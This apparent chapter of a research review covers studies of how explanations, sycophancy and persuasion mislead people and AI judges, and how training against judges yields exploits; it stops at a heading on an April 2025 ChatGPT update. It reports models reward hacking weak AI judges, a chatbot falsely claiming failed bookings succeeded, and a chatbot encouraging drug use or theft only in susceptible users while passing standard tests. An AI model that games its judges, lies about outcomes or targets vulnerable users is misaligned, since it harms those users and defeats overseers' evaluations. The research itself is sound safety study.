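Much of this research began with the hope that explanations would help people notice an AI's mistakes. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested this on three datasets, using an AI about as accurate as the participants. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations didn't add to the improvement. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Accepting wrong advice is called over-reliance.

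### Checking facts with a chatbot's help

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowd workers to judge whether claims were true. Each worker judged 20 claims, half of them false, which other crowd workers had written from Wikipedia to fool people. The workers were split into five groups of 16. The first group saw only the claims. The second also saw ten Wikipedia passages, the third saw a paragraph with ChatGPT's verdict on the claim and an explanation, and the fourth saw both the passages and the paragraph. The fifth saw two ChatGPT paragraphs, one with the case for the claim being true and one with the case for it being false.

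ChatGPT wrote its explanations from the same Wikipedia passages, and its verdict was right for 78% of the claims. On average, its explanations looked like a good substitute for the passages. People were 74% accurate with an explanation, 73% with the passages and 59% with neither, and the explanation took them one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But the average hides a large difference between right and wrong explanations:

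| Shown with the claim | Accuracy where ChatGPT's explanation was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People who read a wrong explanation accepted its verdict about 65% of the time, so they would have done better by guessing. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. Many said that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the subject.

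When people rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself. For example, one explanation called a claim about the burial of the American judge Charles Evans Hughes false, then gave facts that confirmed it. Optimization is likely to remove such contradictions. The models that Wen and colleagues trained with RLHF stopped contradicting themselves, and their wrong answers became harder to spot.

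Giving people the passages as well as the explanation didn't reliably protect them from its errors. When the explanation was wrong, they were 43% accurate, compared with 54% for people who had only the passages. These figures are rough, since each group made only about 70 judgments on such claims.

Reading both sides helped more where the single explanation was wrong, raising accuracy from 35% to 56%, but it lowered accuracy from 87% to 73% where the single explanation was right. With a gain of 21 points and a loss of 14, showing both sides raises overall accuracy only if the single explanation is wrong more than 40% of the time. ChatGPT was wrong 22% of the time, so its single explanations led to higher accuracy overall. Optimization could change this balance if it favored convincing wrong answers.

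Part of the benefit came from ChatGPT's failures to argue for the side it was given. In 27% of cases, readers relied on the fact that both paragraphs reached the same conclusion, which was sometimes the result of such a failure. More often, they chose the better-argued side, which is risky when the model invents evidence. For example, ChatGPT defended a false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in career wins by stating that he ranks third, when he actually ranks fifth.

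The experiment does not show how much of the over-reliance comes from the reasons ChatGPT gave. The single explanation also included ChatGPT's verdict, which people may have followed without paying much attention to the reasons.

### Separating the reasons from the verdict

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) compared AI feedback with and without explanations. In the study, 589 Americans each rated 20 news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each rating, they received feedback from an AI and could change their answer. Some participants saw only a label marking the headline as true or false, while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3. About half of the feedback was deceptive, meaning it labeled a true headline false or a false one true.

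A wrong label with no explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. The label alone therefore accounted for more than two-thirds of the total effect in both cases.

The study's title refers to a different result, that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. The difference was 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. This evidence is weaker because the team hadn't registered the comparison in advance. The comparison also counted movement in either direction, so if people already leaned towards the truth, a deceptive explanation had more room to move them than an honest one.

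Some of the deceptive explanations gave reasons that wouldn't have supported the verdict even if they had been true. These raised belief in false headlines by 0.35 points less than the logically valid ones, so readers did notice some bad logic. An earlier version of the study, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), reports that people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline believed it slightly more after a deceptive explanation. GPT-3 was much weaker than current models, which can presumably write better arguments for either side.

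Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used harder questions. They showed high-school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Each person judged eight answers and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. The five groups of 25 people all saw the AI's answers and differed only in what else they saw.

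| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (false positive rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided arguments and written reasoning persuade people without informing them, and that only the two-sided version helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support such a sharp contrast. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of correct answers by 13.6 points and of wrong ones by only 3.8, so it did give people some useful information. The full reasoning led to the same overall accuracy as the two-sided version, 60.4%. The two-sided version had the lowest false positive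 rate, but each group made only about 100 judgments on wrong answers, so a 7-point gap could easily be chance.

They also asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments but only 56.5% of the full reasoning. A different model, which had no part in producing the answers, had written the one-sided arguments afterwards. If a developer had used these judgments to reward explanations for making the AI's thinking clear, the reward would have favored the explanations least connected to that thinking.

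People judged answers less accurately when they rated the written reasoning helpful. Of those answers, they accepted 86.7% and judged 55.8% correctly. When they rated the reasoning unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% of the answers and judged 66.7% correctly.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in a larger study. In it, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI. The researchers told the AI to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. Average belief changed substantially in both directions, and neither side was consistently more persuasive, although arguing against a theory produced more of the very large changes. People who heard the case for the theory rated the AI as more informative and more collaborative. A later correction reversed the effect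 on their beliefs, but a developer using ratings collected before the correction would have rewarded the AI for promoting the theory.

### Does more persuasive writing persuade more?

If so, asking a model to be persuasive would be enough to mislead people. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this with 320 people in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Participants read a short table of facts about a student or an adult and predicted whether the student would pass a class or whether the adult earned more than a certain amount. They all saw GPT-4o's prediction, either alone or with an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style, depending on their group.

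The explanations had no detectable effect on accuracy. People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave only a prediction, but many of the extra predictions they followed were wrong. As the explanations became more persuasive, reliance leveled off and then fell back with the extreme version, which used exaggerated and manipulative language. People also took longer to respond to that version. The team had predicted that more persuasive explanations would make people rely on the AI more.

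Optimization could still do harm. The model's explanations were written to persuade, but nobody selected them by how people reacted. A search that used people's reactions would have dropped the exaggerated style and kept the plain one. The participants also had advantages that many judges would lack. They could see the facts behind each prediction, and they learned after every decision whether they had been right.

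### When explanations improve judgment

Explanations can make people much better judges. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested several kinds of help on questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. The AI alone was 60% accurate. People who saw only its answer were 48.5% accurate, while those who also read its explanation were 72.5% accurate. Explanations by human experts helped less, and people who read them were 55.5% accurate.

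Even so, people who read the AI's explanations corrected fewer than half of its wrong answers, though this was more than the 27.5% corrected by people who saw only the answer. Given their overall accuracy, those who read the explanations must have accepted more than 87% of its right answers. So these explanations made people more likely both to accept right answers and to correct wrong ones, which the fact-checking explanations did not.

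A likely reason is that an LSAT question contains the information needed to answer it. An explanation can point to the important step, and the reader can check that step in the question. To check a claim about Joe Torre's career wins, the reader needs outside information. The exam study by Palod and colleagues gives some support for this. A one-sided argument raised accuracy from 47.4% to 61.0% among people who thought they could solve a problem with more time, but only from 46.7% to 51.2% among people who had no idea how to solve it. Both groups were small.

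The fact-checkers who had both the passages and an explanation still accepted many wrong verdicts, so having the evidence available isn't enough. Checking probably also needs to be quick, since they would have had to search nearly 2,000 words to find a mistake.

A better average can also be misleading. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured how often people followed correct advice or overruled incorrect advice. Adding explanations improved this figure by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But explanations affected people's willingness to follow the AI about equally whether it was right or wrong, so there was no sign that people had become better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. If an AI is usually right, people can improve their results just by agreeing with it more. Agreeing more is little help in a search for persuasive texts, where the judge has to recognize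 the cases in which the AI is wrong.

### Advice that takes the reader's side

A reply can also win approval by telling people that they behaved well. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans for *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They measured how participants rated such replies and how the replies affected their judgment.

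In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Commenters had decided that the person was in the wrong. Participants then read a reply that either took the person's side or agreed with the commenters. In the third experiment, participants described a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of their conduct. The table gives the estimated effect of approval compared with disapproval, on scales from 1 to 7.

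| | Imagined conflict, varying the reply's tone (804 people) | Imagined conflict, varying the stated source (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |

People therefore gave higher ratings to replies that left them surer of themselves and less willing to apologize. In the imagined conflicts, these were also the replies that most outside observers would have called wrong. This fits the definition of a persuasion exploit if the forum's verdict is a fair measure of quality. A warmer tone didn't change the effect on people's judgment, and neither did telling them a person had written the reply.

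The live chats are harder to interpret because nobody knew who had been at fault. In an earlier version of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report instructing one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. Some people who were told they were right may well have been right. The chats show that talking to a chatbot influenced people, but not that it made their judgment worse.

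The experiments also had no neutral group because, Cheng and colleagues explain, readers often took neutral replies as approval. Without one, the results could reflect the effect of criticism as much as flattery. An advantage of 0.46 points in rated quality is fairly small when the comparison is a chatbot that condemned everything the user had done, though it could still matter under heavy optimization.

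A longer study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), did include a neutral chatbot. For three weeks, 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with an assigned chatbot or had no chatbot. Most people preferred to ask friends and family for advice, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those given the sycophantic chatbot than among those given the neutral one. Feeling understood accounted for much of the difference, but feeling more certain did not. Judges may therefore reward a sycophantic chatbot for reasons unrelated to whether its advice is sound.

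Warning people that an AI may be sycophantic doesn't seem to stop it from influencing them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to an AI about real conflicts. Some saw a warning that the AI might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning made them trust the AI less and see it as less objective, but it didn't reliably change how much the AI convinced them that they were right. A judge could therefore give a text a lower score and still believe it.

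Sycophantic advice isn't always harmful, however. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that talking to an ordinary language model brought people's choices closer together and made them more accurate on questions with a correct answer, even though the model's writing was measurably sycophantic. Making the model more sycophantic weakened the convergence. A flattering answer can still contain something true, so the harm depends on how much useful information comes with the flattery. When a user asks about a quarrel with a friend, the model has only the user's account, so it has less useful information to add.

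### Research ideas, before and after someone tries them

A research proposal is close to the kind of readable hypothesis that imitative generalization would search for. It gives reasons why a method should work, and an expert can judge it before anyone tests the method. In one study, 79 reviewers compared ideas for new ways of prompting language models, and rated those from an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet higher than those from 49 researchers.

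Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had people carry out some of these ideas. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly gave each one an idea on a topic of their choice, without revealing whether a person or the AI had written it. People had written 19 of the ideas and the AI the other 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out their ideas and wrote short papers about the results. Fifty-eight experts, who also didn't know where the ideas had come from, wrote 181 reviews of the papers. The table gives average scores out of 10.

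| | Human ideas: on paper | Human ideas: carried out | AI ideas: on paper | AI ideas: carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before anyone tried the ideas, the AI's ideas scored significantly higher than the human ones on all four measures. After people tried them, the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores. The AI ideas ended up lower on every measure, but with only 43 projects, these final differences could be due to chance. The study gives good evidence that the AI's initial advantage disappeared, but much weaker evidence that its ideas were worse.

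Part of the drop reflects the limits of judging an idea from a written proposal. Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work, or said that everything depended on the results. Reviewers of the finished projects could see the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons, weak measurements and heavy computing requirements. But reviewers had judged the human ideas from proposals too. If the lack of results explained the whole drop, the scores for human ideas should have fallen about as far, yet three of those four scores hardly changed.

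Si and colleagues identified one feature of the AI's proposals that earned credit at first but not later. Six of the AI's ideas included plans for evaluations by people, such as having native speakers rate a model's answers in several languages. This had impressed a reviewer of one proposal, but it was too expensive, so the researchers who carried out these projects used automatic evaluation instead. None of the human ideas needed this change. But leaving out the six ideas didn't alter the main result, so most of the drop must have other causes.

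Selection may be one of them. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the AI system generated 4,000 rough ideas on each topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. If the ranking favored the same promising-sounding features that the human reviewers did, the winners would look better on paper than they were, as the optimizer's curse predicts. The study can't confirm this, because it had no comparison group of unranked AI ideas. The model might instead write proposals that sound better than they are, even without selection.

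The result therefore seems to reflect a limit of judging proposals on paper, which happened to favor the AI. The high-scoring proposals worked like persuasion exploits, but there is no sign that the AI tried to mislead anyone or that its arguments talked experts out of sound objections. A search for high-scoring proposals could exploit this weakness without doing either.

Differences in how the researchers carried out the projects might also have contributed. Those with AI ideas spent an average of 94 hours, compared with 113 for those with human ideas, and 23 of the 66 people who started didn't finish, mostly for personal reasons. But reviewers rated the two groups about equally on code quality and on how closely they followed the original idea.

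The score a proposal gets on paper plays much the same role as the human prior in imitative generalization, while carrying out the idea is more like testing a hypothesis against data. The data would rule out many bad ideas, but the prior would still be needed to choose among the rest. Most of the scores on paper were only weakly related to the later scores, and among the AI's ideas, the more exciting proposals tended to become the less exciting projects. The experts were choosing among reasonable proposals, which is harder than rejecting an obviously silly rule about white ground, but judges would face the same kind of choice once a search had discarded the silly hypotheses.

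## Experiments with AI models as judges

Researchers often use an AI judge in place of a person because it can score a text in seconds. In the study of research ideas, by contrast, 43 people worked for more than 4,000 hours to find out how good 43 proposals were. AI judges also give researchers more control. An AI judge has no memory of earlier trials, so a researcher can show it the same answer with eighty different explanations, whereas a person would soon recognize the question. When a model trains against an AI judge, the researcher can also save every text and score and find the point at which an exploit appeared.

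AI judges may have different weaknesses from people. One AI judge tested in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) accepted a lone "{" as the correct answer to 63% of maths problems, which no person would do. Researchers can compare an AI judge with people, but the results only apply to texts like the ones they checked. Biddulph and Carroll found that their AI judges agreed with two human annotators on 88% of labels, nearly as often as the annotators agreed with each other (93%). In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), however, an AI judge matched 80% of human labels on the 15 software projects used to tune it, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54. Texts that a search has optimized may differ even more from the ones researchers checked.

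### Plausible explanations for wrong answers

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how explanations affect AI judges that can see images. Its benchmark, JUPE, has 250 questions about medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make AI models describe things that aren't there. An AI judge sees the picture, the question and a proposed answer, but not the correct answer. It chooses one of four verdicts, from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". Each question's proposed answer stays fixed while the explanation changes, so any change in the verdict should come from the explanation.

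The main comparison used 180 of the questions, 96 with a wrong proposed answer and 84 with a right one. GPT-5.4 mini wrote the answers and three kinds of supporting explanation:

- A plain justification explains why the answer is right.
- Step-by-step reasoning comes from the model's own attempt to answer the question.
- A persuasive argument uses one of 41 techniques, such as flattery, threats or an appeal to experts.

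The controls were reasoning taken from a different question and filler text that could accompany any picture. The table gives the average rates for 14 AI judges.

| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |
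| Filler | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Borrowed reasoning | 74.5% | 54.0% |

Plain justifications reduced the rejection rate for wrong answers by 12.7 points, about as much as deliberately persuasive arguments did (12.5 points). This raised the false positive rate from about 58% to 70%. When an AI judge had already called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect", it still accepted that answer 36–39% of the time if a supporting explanation was added, compared with 10% if filler was added.

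How rhetorical the explanations were, as rated by three AI models, didn't correlate with their effect on the AI judges across the 41 techniques. For example, threats lowered the judges' rejection of wrong answers by 15.2 points, and packing in information lowered it by 14.4. Similarly, people in the study of neutral and persuasive explanations didn't rely on the AI more when it wrote more persuasively. The most effective techniques also differed between AI judges, so a search against one judge might find a technique that is less effective on another.

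The explanation did have to support the particular answer. Filler made the AI judges slightly stricter, and borrowed reasoning made them so strict that they rejected more than half of the right answers.

### Telling right from wrong, or just accepting more

Explanations made the AI judges accept more right answers and more wrong ones. The two effects nearly cancelled out in overall accuracy, which fell from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, so accuracy alone barely shows how the judges' behavior changed.

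Signal detection theory separates a judge's ability to tell right from wrong from the judge's willingness to say yes. It assumes that each answer gives the judge an impression of how correct it looks. The impressions from wrong answers follow one bell curve, and those from right answers follow another, centered higher. The judge accepts an answer if the impression is above some threshold. Two numbers then describe the judge:

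- d′ (pronounced "d prime") is the distance between the centers of the two curves, in standard deviations. It is 0 for a judge who can't tell right from wrong.
- c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. A lower c means that the judge accepts more of everything.

Write W for the share of wrong answers rejected, R for the share of right answers rejected, and z(p) for the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it. Then

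d′ = z(W) − z(R) and c = ½ [z(W) + z(R)].

The average rejection rates give these results:

| | No explanation | Plain justification |
|---|---|---|
| z(W) | z(0.424) = −0.192 | z(0.297) = −0.533 |
| z(R) | z(0.233) = −0.729 | z(0.126) = −1.146 |
| d′ | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| c | −0.46 | −0.84 |

The threshold, c, fell by 0.38 standard deviations, while d′ hardly changed. When Cai and colleagues calculated the changes for each AI judge and averaged them, they got almost the same result, with −0.39 for c and +0.04 for d′. The change in c is well established, but the change in d′ is much less certain. Its 95% interval runs from −0.16 to +0.26, so explanations could still have made the AI judges noticeably better or worse at telling correct from incorrect.

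People may not respond in quite the same way. In the engineering-exam study, seeing a one-sided argument lowered c from −0.19 to −0.42, calculated with the same formulas, but it raised d′ from 0.16 to 0.44. The groups were small, so the rise in d′ could be due to chance.

The controls show that an explanation's effect on the score depends on how well it supports the answer. A search could therefore raise a wrong answer's score by finding a better-fitting argument for it. If explanations raised every score by the same amount, they would not affect the search, because it only compares candidates' scores.

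Being able to answer a question greatly helped the AI judges reject wrong answers to it, but they didn't reject all of them. On the 70 easy questions in JUPE, the judges got 93% right on their own. They rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers when no explanation was given and 77% when the answers came with a persuasive explanation.

Accurate information can mislead an AI judge too. In a separate test on photographs of everyday scenes, Cai and colleagues drew a red box around the object named in the proposed answer. The box showed the object's location correctly but was not evidence that the answer was right. Twelve AI judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers when given no explanation, 57.5% when given a plain justification, and 50.3% when given both the justification and the box.

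In the main comparison, plain justifications made 12 of the 14 AI judges less likely to reject wrong answers. Rejection rates fell by about 20 points on average for the eight open models and by 4 to 13 points for four of the six commercial models. The other two commercial models rejected more wrong answers, with Gemini 3.1 Pro rising from 61.5% to 67.7% and GPT-5.6 Luna from 28.1% to 38.5%. Any text accompanying the answer made Gemini slightly stricter, and filler had the same effect as a real explanation. Luna became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but filler alone produced more than half of that improvement. On the photographs, plain justifications slightly lowered both models' rejection of wrong answers.

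Cai and colleagues also tried adding a sentence to the instructions of ten AI judges. Without it, the judges rejected 24.4% of wrong answers when they saw persuasive arguments, compared with 40.2% when they saw no explanation. Telling them to be conservative about accepting answers raised the 24.4% to 30.4%, and telling them to work out their own answer first raised it to 27.5%. Warning them that the explanation might be biased or persuasive added less than a percentage point. Warning labels similarly failed to protect people from sycophantic chatbots.

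The instruction to be conservative also made the AI judges reject 14.3% of right answers instead of 11.3%. By the formulas above, d′ rose only from 0.52 to 0.55, so the instruction mostly made the judges stricter about right and wrong answers alike. Its effect varied widely between models. One model's rejection rate for wrong answers rose by 22.7 percentage points, and another's fell by 1.0.

### Training against an AI judge

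The explanations in JUPE were not selected for their success with the AI judges. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) added that selection pressure by training two small language models to solve grade-school maths problems. The reward was an AI judge's confidence that the model's worked solution was right. The judge saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. The table shows results for the smaller model (500 million parameters) over 150 training steps.

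| AI judge | Solutions it accepted, before and after | Solutions that were correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

With the weakest AI judge, the model learned to write solutions that the judge always accepted, even though they were almost always wrong. The best of the four judges in the table prevented this, but the model still didn't improve. The judge may not be the reason, since rewarding this model for correct answers didn't clearly help either. Wang's larger model gained 5.4 points of accuracy when rewarded for correct answers, and none of the AI judges produced a gain that large.

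One solution that fooled the best AI judge was about three children who drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. Its explanation of each step was correct, but it gave the total as 31 instead of 41. A person would catch this by checking the sum, so success against these AI judges doesn't imply success against a careful reader. But the solution had only one error and read well throughout, so it was closer to a persuasion exploit than the garbled summaries that fooled OpenAI's reward model were.

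Wang also asked whether an AI judge's ability matters more than its advantage over the model. Across 12 pairings of judge and model, the judges that were better at telling right solutions from wrong ones at the start accepted fewer wrong solutions by the end. In two comparisons chosen in advance, the judge with the larger advantage over its model was fooled sooner during training, which counts against the idea that the size of the advantage determines how quickly a judge is fooled. But 12 pairings were too few to separate the two explanations statistically.

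Other exploits are cruder. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model trained on maths against a single AI judge earned more reward as its accuracy fell. It started to use authoritative language, claim that problems were flawed, and insert comments written as if by the judge.

Predicting which of an AI judge's weaknesses training will exploit requires knowing how often the model produces each exploit as well as how often the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues reasoned that training can only reinforce an exploit if the model happens to produce it and the judge then rewards it. Before training, they measured how often the model produced each of 14 meaningless patterns and how often the AI judge accepted each one, then multiplied the two rates. Training exploited at least one pattern in 12 of their 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first pattern exploited was the one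 with the highest product. The pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those 12 runs.

In one test, for example, the AI judge accepted the words "Thought process:" 86% of the time and a lone "{" only 69% of the time. But the model produced "{" at least 3.6 times as often, and it learned to exploit "{" first. The prediction applies only to the first exploit, because once one pattern fills most of the model's answers, another that the judge accepts more often can replace it.

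Lyu and colleagues had to add these patterns to the model's earlier training because they were otherwise extremely rare. Only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original model contained one, and training without the additions produced no exploitation in 300 steps. A model that rarely writes misleading text might therefore take a long time to discover a persuasion exploit. But misleading arguments are probably much more common than a lone "{", since language models learn from human writing, which contains plenty of them.

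Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems. The training method compares several answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. When the model can rarely solve the problem, an exploit that the judge accepts may be the only answer to receive any reward, so training reinforces it strongly. This is worrying for schemes meant to answer questions that people find hard.

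One way to reduce the problem is to reward an explanation for helping a reader reach a known answer. *Explanation-Guided Distillation for Human-Aligned LLM-Judges* (2026) trains one model to write explanations and another to use them to rate texts. The first model gets a higher reward when its explanation makes the second more likely to give the rating in the data. This reward resembles the human likelihood in imitative generalization, with an AI model as the reader. It penalizes an explanation that sounds good but leads to the wrong rating, though not one that leads to the right rating for a bad reason, such as the white-ground rule for huskies.

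### Learning stored in readable instructions

The maths models stored whatever they learned about their AI judges in their weights, where nobody can easily read it. Biddulph and Carroll instead used GEPA, which stores what is learned in written instructions, so their experiments closely resemble imitative generalization. A stronger model keeps rewriting the instructions after reading the attempts and their scores. *GEPA* (2025), which introduced the method, argues that a language model can learn more from reading what happened in an attempt than reinforcement learning can from a single score.

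To choose which instructions to revise next, the program compares their scores on a separate set of tasks. It favors instructions that score best on many of these tasks but can pick any that score best on at least one, which keeps the search from focusing only on an early success. When the budget runs out, it returns the instructions with the highest average score.

Biddulph and Carroll gave the search three tasks, each with a deliberate flaw in the scoring:

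- In the first, the model answered multiple-choice exam questions. Half of them came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, for example in a block of data about the question, and the model earned its reward by giving the hinted answer.
- Another was the task described earlier, in which the model gained by endorsing the delusions of trusting users.
- The last was a word game in which the model had to get from one word to another through pairs that occur in common phrases, then list reasons why each pair might be invalid. An AI judge read the whole reply, so an honest criticism could lead it to reject a pair it might otherwise have accepted.

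The word game is the closest of the three to explanation-based reward, because the model's commentary on its answer affected the score. For instance, a model could get from "deep" to "nowhere" by using "deep in" and "nowhere in" and claiming that both were standard phrases. The researchers measured real performance by having an AI model judge the pairs without the commentary, and by checking separately for genuine self-criticism.

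The winning instructions usually described the exploit openly. One set for the delusional users listed signs that a user was a skeptic, such as consulting professionals, or a believer, such as following the AI's advice without review. It also included explanations for the model to cite, such as covert surveillance for believers and stress or fatigue for skeptics.

When a language model deleted these passages, real performance improved even though the score that the search had been maximizing fell. But the researchers had told the model which exploit to remove. A person checking instructions for a new task would have to notice the exploit first.

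Deleting the description of a behavior didn't always remove the behavior, because leftover examples could still encourage it, just as the leftover jargon did with delusional users. In the exam task, some hints were fake computer scripts that graded the answer. Telling the model it was "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made it copy the script's answer more often, although that sentence contains nothing about copying.

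The instructions can also leave out a bad habit that the model already has. In an early version of the word game, the model often skipped the self-criticism without being told to, so the search didn't need to produce an instruction to skip it. The researchers had to reword the task before the instructions could reveal anything. A readable z used by people has a similar limitation, because it can leave out any mistake that its readers would make anyway.

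The exploits were easy to read because the scoring rules graded only the model's answers and did not penalize instructions that sounded bad. In imitative generalization, a person would also score the text for plausibility. "Validate the beliefs of trusting users" would lose points, while "use technical vocabulary" would lose few or none, even if it had much the same effect. This scoring would tend to make the search replace explicit descriptions with harmless-looking ones. The leftover phrases show that such wording exists, but nobody has tested how often a search would find it.

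*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes an AI judge that graded written rationales and gave too much weight to certain keywords. A search over instructions exploited this by making every rationale begin with boilerplate full of those words. Someone who saw only one rationale might mistake the vocabulary for expertise, even though the trick was obvious in the instructions.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

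AI models can also simulate a chatbot's users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used simulated users because repeated training on real ones would have been costly and, in some of its settings, unethical. The researchers began with a small version of Meta's Llama 3 that already had safety training. Simulated users talked to the model and gave feedback, the researchers trained it on the conversations with especially good or bad feedback, and the cycle repeated.

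In one setting, a user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give bad feedback when told about it. The chatbot learned to claim the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. This closely matches the theoretical example of an assistant that hides error messages from a judge who sees only a log. In another setting, users said they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and the chatbot learned to encourage them. These behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training.

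Not everyone would reward such encouragement, so Williams and colleagues repeated the drug-and-theft setting with a mixed population. Most of the simulated users responded well to sound advice. The rest gave good feedback when the chatbot supported their plans, and their background notes suggested that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their plans while behaving properly with everyone else. It also learned to do this when the two groups' descriptions differed in other ways.

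Such a small group is enough because the chatbot can tell the two kinds of users apart and give each the replies they rate well. If it had to give everyone the same reply, the 98% who disliked harmful encouragement would outweigh the 2% who rewarded it. Treating users differently also makes the behavior hard to find by testing. The chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language as it had before training.

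The researchers tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data, though they improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. Having another AI model remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, it stopped the lies, which were the easiest exploit to recognize, but the chatbot still discouraged users in subtler ways that were harder to catch, such as asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

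Changing the reward may work better than filtering. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found that rewarding a model only for how much it changed people's beliefs, regardless of how it did so, substantially increased manipulative strategies and fabrication. Combining three changes could improve both the model's conduct and its persuasiveness: giving it explicit guidance on strategy, starting from a better-prepared model, and making the reward depend on the methods used.

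Real users may be less predictable than simulated ones. Williams and colleagues assume that some real users reward bad advice but don't estimate how many. They argue that the result matters even if only a small minority do, since the chatbot can learn to find those users.

They also point out that paid judges are usually harder to target than users, because the model has no information about the person who will score its answer and can learn only what works on judges in general. A hypothesis z that everyone reads in the same form has the same protection, because one text can't flatter readers with different politics. A z too large to read would lose this protection if people consulted it through an AI assistant that adapted its answers to each of them.

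## Evidence from deployed systems

In simulations, a chatbot trained on users' feedback learned to give bad advice to the users who rewarded it. In April 2025, OpenAI gave real users' feedback more influence over ChatGPT, then withdrew the update within days because it flattered people too much.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

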